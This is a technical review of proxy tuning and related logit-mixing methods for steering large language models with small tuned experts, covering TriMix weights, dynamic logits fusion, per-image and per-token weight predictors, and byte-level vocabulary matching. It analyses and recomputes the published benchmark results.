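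Contrary to the trend, TriMix lowered scores in some languages. The 14B Qwen model fell from 35.7 alone to 33.6 with TriMix in Tibetan, and the 12B Gemma model fell from 57.6 to 55.9 in Uyghur. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer is the cause in Tibetan and Mongolian, because Qwen2.5 encodes Tibetan about ten times less efficiently than English.

The large gain with Llama 2 comes from topic classification. In the four Indian languages, TriMix averaged 66% on that task, compared with 46% for proxy tuning. On reading comprehension, both averaged 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

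### The weights behind the scores

For the smallest pair, 1.5B and 3B, Zhang, Lin and colleagues also searched for the weights that gave the highest score on each task, then compared the average weights with those from the two rules. The column for c can be calculated from the other two.

| Weights | a (large model) | b (expert) | c (anti-expert) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by search | 0.33 | 0.74 | −0.07 | 33.6 |
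| Perplexity rule | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 31.1 |
| Entropy rule | 0.95 | 0.61 | −0.56 | 27.4 |
| Proxy tuning | 1 | 1 | −1 | 27.5 |

The best weights found by search favour the expert by more than two to one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence against the assumption, which they see in proxy tuning, that the large model should dominate. They argue that the perplexity rule works because its weights are close to those found by search.

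The rule's weights are not very close to the best ones, though. The lowest value it could choose for a was 0.1, so an average of 0.11 means it chose the lowest value almost every time. The best values of a had a standard deviation of 0.26 across tasks, compared with only 0.05 for the rule's. In effect, the rule found one good setting for this pair and hardly adapted it. The search is also an unreliable guide, because it used the test scores to pick the best of 49 pairs of weights. Some winners will have been lucky, which inflates the 33.6 and adds noise to the average weights.

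In the last column of weights, c is near zero, so the anti-expert has little effect and the formula is close to a weighted average of the large model's and the expert's logits. Compared with proxy tuning, the best weights therefore both reduce the large model's influence and nearly remove the subtraction.

The paper's published grid of scores can be used to separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the balance between the large model and the expert. Proxy tuning, which weights the two models equally, has an average score of 27.5. Equal weights without the subtraction (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) give 28.6. Still without subtraction, giving the expert most of the weight (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) raises the score to 31.0, while giving the large model most of it (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) lowers the score to 25.6. For this pair, then, the balance mattered much more than the subtraction.

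The same grid includes the formula that fixes the small tuned model's weight at 1 and gives the large model a weight of a and the small untuned model a weight of −a. At a = 0 this is the small tuned model alone, and at a = 1 it is proxy tuning.

| a, with b = 1 | Multiple choice | Answers in English | Writing in the language | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert alone) | 48.3 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 30.7 |
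| 0.1 | 49.0 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 31.1 |
| 0.3 | 48.7 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 46.3 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 29.1 |
| 1 (proxy tuning) | 45.4 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 27.5 |

Giving the large model a small weight helps with multiple choice and with answers in English, but a larger weight hurts. For writing in the target language, no pair of weights on the grid beat the small tuned model alone. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 1 match the perplexity rule's score of 31.1.

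Lowering the shift weight b would not have fixed proxy tuning. With the large model's weight a held at 1, reducing b from 1 to 0.1 lowered the score from 14.1 to 11.0 for writing in the language and from 14.1 to 11.1 for answers in English. The large model had too much weight, and standard proxy tuning has no setting to reduce it.

### A different failure with the 14B model

The explanation that a weak large model outweighs the expert fits the 14B model less well, because that model is stronger than the expert. The individual task scores show where proxy tuning did worse. The averages here are over the four languages.

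| Tasks | 1.5B expert | 14B model | Proxy tuning | TriMix, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.7 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 16.3 |
| The other six | 33.5 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| All seven | 30.7 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 36.1 |

Proxy tuning's whole deficit comes from mathematics, where it solved far fewer problems than either component solved alone. The drop occurred in all four languages, for example from 25.7% to 6.5% in Uyghur, so it is unlikely to be chance. On the other six tasks, proxy tuning scored 1.7 points higher than the 14B model and came within a point of TriMix.

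The shift is a more likely cause of the low mathematics score than the large model, since a model that solves 19% of the problems cannot be lowering the score of an expert that solves 14%. For comparison, Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a form of contrastive decoding without the large model, using weights of 0, 1.5 and −0.5. This exaggerates what the expert learned from the extra text. Its average in mathematics was 8.9%, well below the expert's 13.7%. The extra training taught the small model a language, and pushing further in that direction seems to disrupt step-by-step reasoning. Having to reason in English is probably not the cause, since proxy tuning improved the 14B model's translations into English from all four languages. The paper does not examine this failure.

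### What each vector contributes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the three vectors one at a time to find out which matters most. They ran this test on the Kazakh tasks, using the 1.5B expert, the 7B large model and the perplexity rule.

| Version | Average score in Kazakh |
|---|---|
| Full TriMix | 38.1 |
| Without task skill | 37.2 |
| Without scale | 33.9 |
| Without language skill | 30.5 |

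Language skill contributed the most, at 7.6 points, which is consistent with the high weight on the expert. Without language skill, the combination scored the same as the 7B model alone (30.5), and without scale it scored almost the same as the expert alone (33.8). Instruction tuning contributed less than a point, perhaps because the worked examples in the prompt already showed what to do. A large untuned model might therefore have worked nearly as well. These results come from only one language and one pair of models.

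The expert can be useful before it is fully trained. In another test on Kazakh, the researchers stopped the extra training of a 7B expert after an eighth of its planned steps. The expert scored 38.1 alone, the 14B model scored 34.6 alone, and the two combined scored 41.3. After a quarter of the steps, the expert scored 42.1 alone and the combination scored 44.2.

### Does distance from the base model explain the weights?

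Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose a reason why the expert needs more weight in some domains than in others. The expert and the large model both differ from the small untuned model. If one differs much more than the other, it will dominate an equally weighted sum, so the other should get more weight to restore the balance.

They tested this by measuring the KL divergence of each model from the small untuned one. For programming, the 3B model and a code expert had diverged almost equally, by about 0.14. Equal weights should work in this case, though Liu and colleagues had only limited success with them. The code expert had trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, while the language experts had typically trained on fewer than a billion. The first two columns of figures below give the divergences for the language experts. The others show how far the expert was ahead of the 3B model and how far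 TriMix, with the perplexity rule, was ahead of proxy tuning.

| Language | KL, 3B large model | KL, 1.5B expert | Expert's lead over large model | TriMix's lead over proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 2.233 | 1.077 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Uyghur | 2.124 | 1.080 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Tibetan | 1.387 | 0.972 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mongolian | 1.859 | 1.823 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Four languages are too few to tell whether the divergences or the expert's lead over the large model explains TriMix's gains over proxy tuning. TriMix gained more where the divergences were more lopsided, and it gained nothing for Mongolian, where they were almost equal. But the expert's lead accounts for this pattern about as well, because giving the expert more weight helps a lot where it is much better than the large model and makes little difference where the two are equally good.

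The Mongolian result also counts against the paper's premise that a large divergence is a sign that a model has specialised sufficiently. The Mongolian expert diverged the most of the four, but the extra training raised its score by only 1.5 points, from 20.0 to 21.5. The Uyghur expert diverged much less and gained 15.1 points. Divergence measures how much a model has changed, which may have little to do with how much it has learned. By the paper's reasoning, a model that had changed only slightly because it had learned nothing would deserve a high weight.

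The imbalance is also too small to explain the weights. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Averaged over the four languages, the large model's divergence is 1.5 times the expert's, so its logits have moved only about 1.2 times as far, which would call for a b about 1.2 times a. The search gave a ratio of 2.2, and the perplexity rule gave about 8. The approximation is crude for divergences above 1, but both ratios are well above 1.2.

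The measurement is also limited to the first token of each response. That token may well be the answer in a multiple-choice task, but it is only a small part of a translation or a worked solution, and the divergences over the rest of the text could be quite different.

### How far the claim reaches

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report average weights only for the 1.5B and 3B pair, in which the expert alone scores 30.7 and the large model 24.8. We would expect the better model to get more weight, so we can infer little from this finding about pairs in which the large model is better.

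The 14B model would be the natural test, since it scores 34.4 alone, but the paper and its appendices don't give the weights chosen for it. The 0.33 and 0.74 shown beside a 14B model in a diagram of the method are the averages from the search with the 3B model. The weights for Gemma 3 are missing too, and there the large model leads by almost 15 points. TriMix scored 48.0 with that pair, 17 points above the expert alone, which would be surprising if the large model's weight were only 0.1. The rule may well have favoured the large model here. If so, the rule's advantage is that it adjusts the balance between the models, and it would be wrong to conclude that the small model should get priority.

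*Apollo* (2024) provides independent evidence from medicine. It trained a small model with 1.8 billion parameters on medical text in six languages, then used it to steer Qwen-7B through standard proxy tuning, with equal weights. It tested the steered model on multiple-choice medical questions.

| Language (accuracy in %) | 1.8B expert alone | 7B model alone | Proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.9 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
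| Arabic | 34.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| English | 45.4 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| Hindi | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| French | 38.0 | 37.7 | 43.3 |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Average | 41.5 | 37.9 | 39.3 |

(The paper prints an average of 40.79 for proxy tuning, but its scores for the six languages work out to 39.3.)

In Chinese, Arabic and English, where the expert was clearly better than the large model, equal weights gave a worse result than the expert alone. The combination beat both models in French, where they were about equally good, and in Spanish, where the large one was ahead. The Hindi results are uninformative because every score is close to guessing. The weights should depend on which model is better at the task rather than on how scarce text is in the language, since English and Chinese both have plenty of text.

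The case for letting the small tuned model outweigh the large one is strong when the small one does better alone, which someone with even a few dozen labelled examples can check by running each model separately. The successes reported by Hayase and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this, since both steered strong large models and left the large models' weight at one. When the large model is better, the published results show that weights of 1, 1 and −1 can be improved on, but not that the small tuned model should outweigh the large one.

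## Can the weight be chosen afresh for each input or token?

Standard proxy tuning adds the same multiple of the shift at every token, and TriMix's perplexity and entropy rules set the weights only once per task. But a single answer can include steps that the expert has learned and facts that only the large model has learned, so several methods recompute the weights for each input or token. These methods are worth using only if they outperform well-chosen fixed weights, not just the default of 1, 1 and −1.

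### Fitting fixed weights to labelled examples

The most direct way to choose fixed weights is to take held-out examples, meaning ones that no model saw in training, and find the weights that give the correct answers the highest probability. The loss to minimise is

L(a, b, c) = average of −ln P(correct token)

where P comes from softmax(a × z + b × z⁺ + c × z⁻). Pretraining minimises the same quantity by adjusting billions of parameters. Here only three numbers change, so each model needs to process the examples just once.

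This problem is easy to solve. If sⱼ is the weighted sum of logits for token j and y is the correct token, the loss on one example is

ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s_y

Each sⱼ is linear in the weights, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. An optimiser moving downhill therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one, so a grid search over the weights is unnecessary.

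Suppose two held-out questions have two possible answers each, and the anti-expert gives both answers equal logits. On the first question, the large model favours the right answer by 2 logits and the expert favours it by 1. On the second, the large model favours the wrong answer by 3 and the expert favours the right one by 2. Equal weights of 1 give an average loss of 0.68, mostly because the combination gets the second question wrong. Halving the large model's weight cuts the average loss to 0.30, and the combination then gets both questions right.

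Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, fitted weights this way for multiple-choice questions. They tuned Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B separately on each of six question sets, then fitted one weight for each model. This isn't proxy tuning, since the large model is itself tuned and there is no anti-expert, but the fitting works the same way. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

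| Method | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 71.5 | 4.234 |
| Large model alone | 86.6 | 2.075 |
| Large model with a fitted temperature | 86.6 | 0.496 |
| Both models, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 84.3 | 1.442 |
| Both models, fitted weights | 86.8 | 0.469 |

Nearly all the improvement in loss comes from making the large model less confident, which temperature scaling can do without a second model. The fitted weights have the same effect because they add up to well below one. On OpenBookQA, another of the six sets, they were about 0.22 for the large model and 0.13 for the small one. The benefit is better calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Adding the small model changed the chosen answer on only 0.5% to 2.1% of questions.

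A poor ratio between the weights can make the combination worse than the large model alone. In the table, equal weights scored below the large model and 2.5 points below the fitted weights. Fitting can also discard a model that contributes nothing. When Akturk and colleagues started from models that another method had already calibrated, the small model's weight fell to almost zero on two of the six sets.

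Fitting on a random fifth of the held-out examples hardly changed the loss on five of the sets, but the results were noisier on ARC-Challenge, where a fifth is only about 60 questions. Akturk and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled examples are enough for the fit.

Fitting weights for longer text is harder. The loss measures how well the combination predicts each token of a reference answer given the correct earlier tokens. When the model writes its own answer, it has to continue from any mistakes it has made, so the weights with the lowest loss may not produce the best answers.

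### Ignoring the large model on unlikely tokens

The safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues tested in emulated fine-tuning amounts to varying the weights between candidate tokens within a single step. It selects the expert's likeliest tokens, just enough to hold a chosen share of the expert's probability. These keep the usual weights of 1 for the large model, 1 for the expert and −1 for the untuned small model, and all other tokens get weights of 0, 1 and 0. Fewer tokens are selected when the expert is more confident.

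In the original three-token example, the expert's probabilities are 17.1%, 76.6% and 6.3%, so a 90% cutoff includes the first two tokens in the set and excludes the third. The large model gives the third token 9.0% and the anti-expert gives it 14.0%. Their ratio, 0.64, would normally lower the token's probability. Replacing it with 1 raises the final probability from 3.9% to 6.0%. The safeguard prevents unlikely tokens from getting an undeserved boost, but it also discards the large model's evidence against them.

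This may be why a 95% cutoff barely reduced factual errors and stricter ones increased them. The rule only guards against extreme ratios and doesn't adjust the balance between the large model and the expert on the tokens likely to be chosen.

### Matching the distance that tuning moves a model

The ideal α at a given position depends on how direct tuning would change the large model there, which nobody can measure without doing the tuning. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, therefore assume that at every token, tuning would move the large model's distribution as far as it moved the small model's.

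They measure distance by KL divergence in both directions. Let p_α be the large model's distribution after adding α times the shift. The method, called dynamic logits fusion, chooses the α that minimises

(KL(p_α‖p) − KL(p⁺‖p⁻))² + (KL(p‖p_α) − KL(p⁻‖p⁺))²

At each token, the program does the following:

1. It computes the distributions of the large model, the expert and the anti-expert.
2. It calculates the two divergences between the expert and the anti-expert. These are the targets.
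3. It tries values of α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and calculates the two divergences between the steered and unsteered large model for each.
4. It keeps the α whose divergences come closest to the targets, and uses it to choose the next token.

The method needs no labelled examples and no training beyond the expert's. The large model's weight stays at one, so only the strength of the shift varies.

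In the original three-token example, the large model's logits are 2, 1 and 0. It prefers the first token, as the anti-expert does, and the rule picks α = 1. The outcome is very different if the large model already prefers the second token. Let its logits be 1, 3 and 0, while the expert's remain 1, 2.5 and 0 and the anti-expert's 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The large model now gives the second token 84%, which is more than the expert's 77%, so it seems to have little to learn from the expert. But these are the figures for different values of α:

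| α | Steered probabilities (%) | KL(p_α‖p) | KL(p‖p_α) | Mismatch to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4, 84.4, 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 1.1, 98.2, 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.217 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.1, 99.8, 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.571 | 0.242 |
| Target | | 0.645 | 0.654 | 0 |

The mismatch keeps falling as α rises, so the rule gives the largest value allowed, 2. The first divergence can never reach its target, because it would be only −ln 0.844, or 0.170, even if the second token had a probability of 100%. The second divergence would reach its target at an α of about 2.2, just above the cap.

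Fan and colleagues interpret a high α as a sign that a step needs more of the expert's knowledge, and a low one as a sign that preserving the large model's own abilities matters more. The example shows that this interpretation is unreliable. The rule chooses the α that moves the large model's distribution a given distance, and a confident distribution that already agrees with the expert takes a large α to move. When Fan and colleagues plotted α for an arithmetic problem, it fluctuated from token to token. Some of the peaks could be tokens where the expert was badly needed, but others could be tokens that both models already predicted confidently.

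A larger weight does little harm when the models agree, since greedy decoding picks the same token anyway. It is riskier when the large model is confident and the expert is wrong. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the large model gives the right one a probability of 99%. The anti-expert gives each 50%, but after tuning, the expert gives the wrong one 88%. Standard proxy tuning, with α = 1, lowers the right token's probability to 93%. The dynamic rule sets α to 1.6, which lowers it to 80%.

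The assumption of equal distances is doubtful for the same reason. Where a large model already behaves as tuning would teach it to, direct tuning should hardly change it, even if tuning changes the small model a lot. Fan and colleagues could have measured the distances, because they had directly tuned large models for comparison, but they judge the assumption only by the resulting scores.

### Results with one expert

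Fan and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with two pairs of small models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 1.1 billion. They tuned a separate expert for each task except TruthfulQA, for which they used existing chat models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. CNN/DailyMail tests summarization of news stories, scored by how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference.

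| Test (scores in %) | Untuned 13B | Directly tuned 13B | 7B expert | 7B pair, α = 1 | 7B pair, dynamic α | 1.1B expert | 1.1B pair, α = 1 | 1.1B pair, dynamic α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 6.9 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 18.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
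| CNN/DailyMail | 8.9 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 57.9 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| Average | 29.9 | 47.8 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 34.4 |

The paper reports that the method closes 96.4% of the performance gap with the 7B pair. That figure is the steered model's average score divided by the directly tuned model's (46.09/47.79). By the same calculation, the untuned model would already have closed 63% of the gap. If the gap is instead measured from the untuned model's score, dynamic weights close about 90% of it, α = 1 closes about 81%, and the 7B expert alone closes about 80%.

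Dynamic weights beat α = 1 on all five tests, though about half of the total gain with the 7B pair comes from TriviaQA. On that test, the steered model did slightly better than the fully tuned one, but full tuning also did worse than tuning the 13B model with LoRA, which scored 61.9%.

The gain over α = 1 was larger with the 1.1B pair, at 4.3 points on average compared with 1.7 for the 7B pair. But the gap closed was only about 25%, and less than 1% with α = 1. (The paper prints higher averages for these two rows, 34.86 and 31.74, which would make the figures 28% and 10%. The scores for the individual tests don't support them.)

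On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the 1.1B pair made the large model worse. Dynamic weights reduced the loss, with MMLU falling from 51.3% to 48.3% instead of to 39.9%, but leaving out the shift would have been better. The search includes α = 0, but the rule can't detect a bad expert. It makes a large change to the large model whenever tuning made a large change to the small one, even if the small model got worse or simply has less knowledge than the large one.

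Fan and colleagues also compared the dynamic rule with fixed α values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the dynamic rule did better on every test. This supports varying α, but three values are a coarse search. The large model's weight was also always one, so the comparison left out combinations that reduce that model's influence, which TriMix found useful.

### Several experts at once

When it isn't clear in advance which expert a question needs, the formula can add several shifts, each with its own weight:

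z + Σₜ αₜ(zₜ⁺ − z⁻)

Here zₜ⁺ are the logits of expert t. Fan and colleagues minimise the total mismatch between the steered model's divergences and each expert's. Trying every combination of weights would take too long, so the program applies only one expert at each token.

A weakness of this objective is that it doesn't measure whether an expert's subject fits the question. The sum of squared differences from several numbers is smallest at their average, so the target is to move the large model by the experts' average distance. Fan and colleagues show an abstract algebra question on which the arithmetic expert had the most influence, especially early in the answer, and take this as evidence that the method selects suitable expertise. That may be what happened, but it is one example, and an expert can also be selected just because its shift moves the large model by about the target distance.

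The results with four experts are much weaker than with one. The experiment combined 7B experts for GSM, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and CNN/DailyMail, and included MMLU as a task for which no expert had been trained. The overall score gives half the weight to the four trained tasks and half to MMLU.

| Scores in % | Untuned 13B | Four 7B experts | 13B tuned on mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 6.9 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
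| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 22.5 | 62.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 8.9 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| Overall | 37.9 | 39.4 | 45.7 |

The paper's figure of 86.3% is again a ratio of scores, and the method closed only about 19% of the gap. Almost all of the improvement is in arithmetic. The TriviaQA score fell by 14 points, even though one of the four experts scored 52.1% on its own. Fan and colleagues attribute such losses to conflicts between tasks, which they can't resolve without the experts' training data. With four 1.1B experts, the overall score was 32.6%, lower than the untuned model's.

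### Predicting the weights from an image

Another approach is to learn from examples which weights suit which inputs. Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, do this for models that write captions for images. Their formula lets all three weights vary between 0 and 1, with the anti-expert's subtracted:

w₁ × z + w₂ × z⁺ − w₃ × z⁻

A small network, the weight predictor, sets the weights. An existing image model turns the picture into 768 numbers that describe its content. Two more layers, the only part that needs training, turn these numbers into the three weights. The predictor runs once per image, before the caption begins, so every token in a caption uses the same weights.

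To train it, Azim and colleagues have the large model, the expert and the anti-expert each write a caption for every training image. They score each caption with CIDEr, which measures how closely its word sequences match those of reference captions and counts distinctive sequences more heavily. Each model's target weight is its score divided by the sum of the three. If the large model scores 0.6, the expert 0.9 and the anti-expert 0.3, the targets are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

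These targets make sense for the two models whose logits are added, since the better one gets more weight. They are harder to justify for the anti-expert, because the better its caption, the more strongly the formula subtracts its logits. If its score rose from 0.3 to 0.6, its target would rise from a third to two thirds of the expert's. Azim and colleagues say that a higher weight on the anti-expert suppresses hallucinations (details that aren't in the image). But an anti-expert that hallucinates a lot would get a low score, and so a low weight.

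If all three captions score the same, the targets are 1/3 each, which is equivalent to standard proxy tuning under greedy decoding. If the anti-expert's captions are worthless, its weight is zero and the formula is a weighted sum of the other two models' logits. So compared with standard proxy tuning, the method mostly weakens the subtraction, much as the best weights in TriMix did.

Azim and colleagues also fitted weights to each test image separately, minimising the loss on its reference caption over about 500 steps. This per-sample optimisation uses the same caption it is tested against, so it is useful only as an estimate of what ideal weights could achieve. The weight predictor doesn't use the reference captions of test images.

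The main results are averages over ten model families. ROCOv2 and IU-Xray contain medical images, Flickr30k has everyday photographs, and TextCaps has pictures with writing in them.

| CIDEr score | Directly tuned | Standard proxy tuning | Predicted weights | Weights fitted to the test caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOv2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| IU-Xray | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Flickr30k | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
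| TextCaps | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On all four datasets, the predicted weights did better than the weights fitted to the test captions. Azim and colleagues explain that the fitting maximised the probability of the reference caption, which isn't the same as producing a caption with a high CIDEr score. If this reasonable explanation is right, per-sample optimisation doesn't give an upper limit on caption scores, and the weights with the lowest loss may not produce the best text.

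Standard proxy tuning was an easy baseline to beat here because it did unusually badly. Azim and colleagues also measured BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a caption with that of the reference. With Qwen2.5-VL on ROCOv2, standard proxy tuning scored 0.62, while the unsteered large model scored 0.78.

The comparison with well-chosen fixed weights is more informative. For the same model and dataset, they searched for the best fixed setting, apparently by varying only α:

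| Qwen2.5-VL on ROCOv2 | CIDEr | BERTScore | Captions with hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 0.09 | 0.76 | 14% |
| Predicted weights | 0.11 | 0.79 | 12% |

This suggests a small benefit, but the paper's scores are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives the predicted weights a BERTScore of 0.76 or 0.80 in what seems to be the same setting, and that difference of 0.04 is larger than the 0.03 by which the predicted weights beat the fixed ones. If the search did vary only α, part of the benefit could also come from letting all three weights vary, rather than from choosing them separately for each image.

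On ROCOv2, the expert's predicted weight clusters around 0.35 for simpler images and 0.75 for more complex ones. Azim and colleagues also found that captions were better when the predicted weights were closer to their targets, with a correlation of 0.92 over 500 images. This doesn't prove that better weights improve captions, because difficult images could make both worse. A better test would be to give each image the weights predicted for a different one, which should remove any benefit of matching weights to images.

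### Training a gate to set weights at every token

*DLLG* (dynamic logit-level gating; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a network to set the weights, but this one updates them at every token. It combines several specialised models of the same size, such as one for mathematics and one for code, by adding their logits with weights between 0 and 1. The method is related to proxy tuning, but it has no anti-expert, so it doesn't transfer a shift from small models to a large one.

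The network, called a gate, takes as input each model's hidden state, the list of internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. The gate is a language model with half a billion parameters, so it can use all the text so far. It would not work with a closed model that provides only its logits, because it needs the hidden states.

Li and colleagues trained the gate on about 24,000 mathematics and programming problems. Each specialised model first tried to solve every problem, and an automatic check labelled its answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. The gate then read the reference answer one token at a time, and at each token training pushed the weight for each model towards that model's label for the problem.

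Predictions that minimise squared error approach the average of the labels, so the weight estimates the probability that a model would solve the whole problem, given the text so far. It doesn't measure the quality of that model's next token. The weights can still shift within an answer because the gate can learn, for instance, that passages of code tend to appear in problems that the coding model solves. In one example, the mathematics model had the most weight in the early reasoning, and the coding model had more once the program began.

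Li and colleagues tested the gate with three models of 1.5 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, and with three of 0.5 billion on seven.

| Average score (%) | 1.5B models | 0.5B models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| Equal weights | 46.6 | 32.8 |
| Weights from entropy | 47.6 | 30.9 |
| Weights from perplexity | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| One model chosen per question (best method) | 48.3 | 30.6 |
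| DLLG | 49.6 | 33.8 |

The gate had the best average at both model sizes. Weighting by perplexity or entropy beat equal weights with the larger models but did worse with the smaller ones, so these signals are less dependable than a gate trained on correct answers.

DLLG's lead is partly due to its training on related tasks. With the 1.5B models, it beat the perplexity weights by 2.9 points on the four benchmarks related to its training data, but by only 0.8 points on the other four. Some of the tests are also small. Li and colleagues used 128 problems from GSM, so each problem changes the score by 0.8 points.

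A similar gate could in principle set α in proxy tuning, but it would need different labels, ones that record whether the large model does better with the shift or without it. The small expert's success on a problem by itself is a poor guide to whether its shift will help a large model. On MathVision, for example, the vision-language expert improved a much stronger model.

### What the methods need and what they gain

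| Method | How often the weights change | What it needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted fixed weights (Akturk and colleagues) | Never | A few hundred labelled examples | Much better calibration than the large model alone, but almost the same accuracy |
| Conservative re-weighting (Mitchell and colleagues) | For each token in the vocabulary, at every step | A cutoff | 0.289 errors per response instead of 0.300 |
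| Dynamic logits fusion (Fan and colleagues) | At every step | A search over α, but no labels | 1.7 points better than α = 1 with a 7B pair, 4.3 with a 1.1B pair |
| Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning (Azim and colleagues) | For each image | Images with reference captions and a trained predictor | CIDEr of 0.11 instead of 0.09 for the best fixed weights |
| DLLG (Li and colleagues) | At every step | About 24,000 problems with checkable answers, a trained gate and access to hidden states | 3.1 points better than equal weights with 1.5B models |

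The results come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that choosing weights afresh can improve on the default, but whether it beats good fixed weights is much less clear. Fan and colleagues compared their method with only three values of α, and Li and colleagues compared theirs with equal weights and with rules that don't use labels. Azim and colleagues did search for good fixed weights, but their method beat those weights only slightly, and their figures are inconsistent.

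Someone with a few hundred labelled examples would therefore do well to fit three fixed weights first, and use a more elaborate method only if it does better on further examples. Without labels, dynamic logits fusion is the easiest method to apply, and it beat α = 1 on every test with a single expert. But it can't detect when an expert is too weak to help, so a user still needs some evidence that the small model has learned something the large one lacks.

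## What does proxy tuning need in order to run, and what does it cost?

Proxy tuning avoids training a large model, but it works only if all three models share a vocabulary and the user can access the large model's logits at every step. Every answer also requires running three models instead of one.

### Matching vocabularies

Models from one family usually share a vocabulary. Fan and colleagues could steer Llama 2 13B with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama because TinyLlama uses Llama 2's vocabulary.

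If the models have different vocabularies, the same logit entry can stand for unrelated tokens, so adding the logits is meaningless. Matching tokens by spelling only partly solves this. Suppose one model has a single token for " world" and another splits it into " wor" and "ld". The second model's score for " wor" covers every word the model starts with that token, so no entry in the first model's vocabulary corresponds to it. The two models would also be at different places in the text after one step.

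Hayase and colleagues get around this by making every model predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. The 256 possible bytes are the same for all models. Converting a model takes no retraining. Suppose a model gives the tokens "Tokyo", "Toledo" and "Kyoto" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The next byte is then "T" with a probability of 0.7 and "K" with 0.3. If the program picks "T", the next byte must be "o", and the one after that is "k" with a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Another model may build these names from shorter tokens, but its predictions can also be converted to probabilities for "T" and "K". The program takes the logarithms of the byte probabilities and combines them with the usual formula.

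Many token sequences can begin with the same bytes, so the program keeps a tree of the sequences that fit the text so far and that the tokenizer could produce, and adds up their probabilities. The tree stays small. For random 100-character passages, it needed an average of 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary tokenization.

Hayase and colleagues used one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B:

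| Test (scores in %) | Untuned Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B expert | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM's arithmetic problems, the combination beat the better of its two components by 21 points. The gain on MMLU is harder to interpret, because the untuned model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing and probably didn't answer in the required format. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended instructions, the published scores show no gain over the expert, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The comparison didn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't calculate how much of the gap to direct tuning the combination closed.

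Working in bytes is slow because each step produces one byte instead of a whole token. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.85 seconds to write 512 bytes token by token and 13.7 seconds byte by byte, and proxy tuning has to run two more models. The byte-level method supports the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and many other open models, but not those of Gemma or Kimi K2.

### What the large model has to reveal

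At every step, the program needs the large model's logit for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 numbers for Llama 3.1. It then has to add the token it selects to the answer and have the large model continue from there, even if the large model alone would have produced a different one. Anyone running an open-weight model can do both, but with a closed model it depends on the provider's interface.

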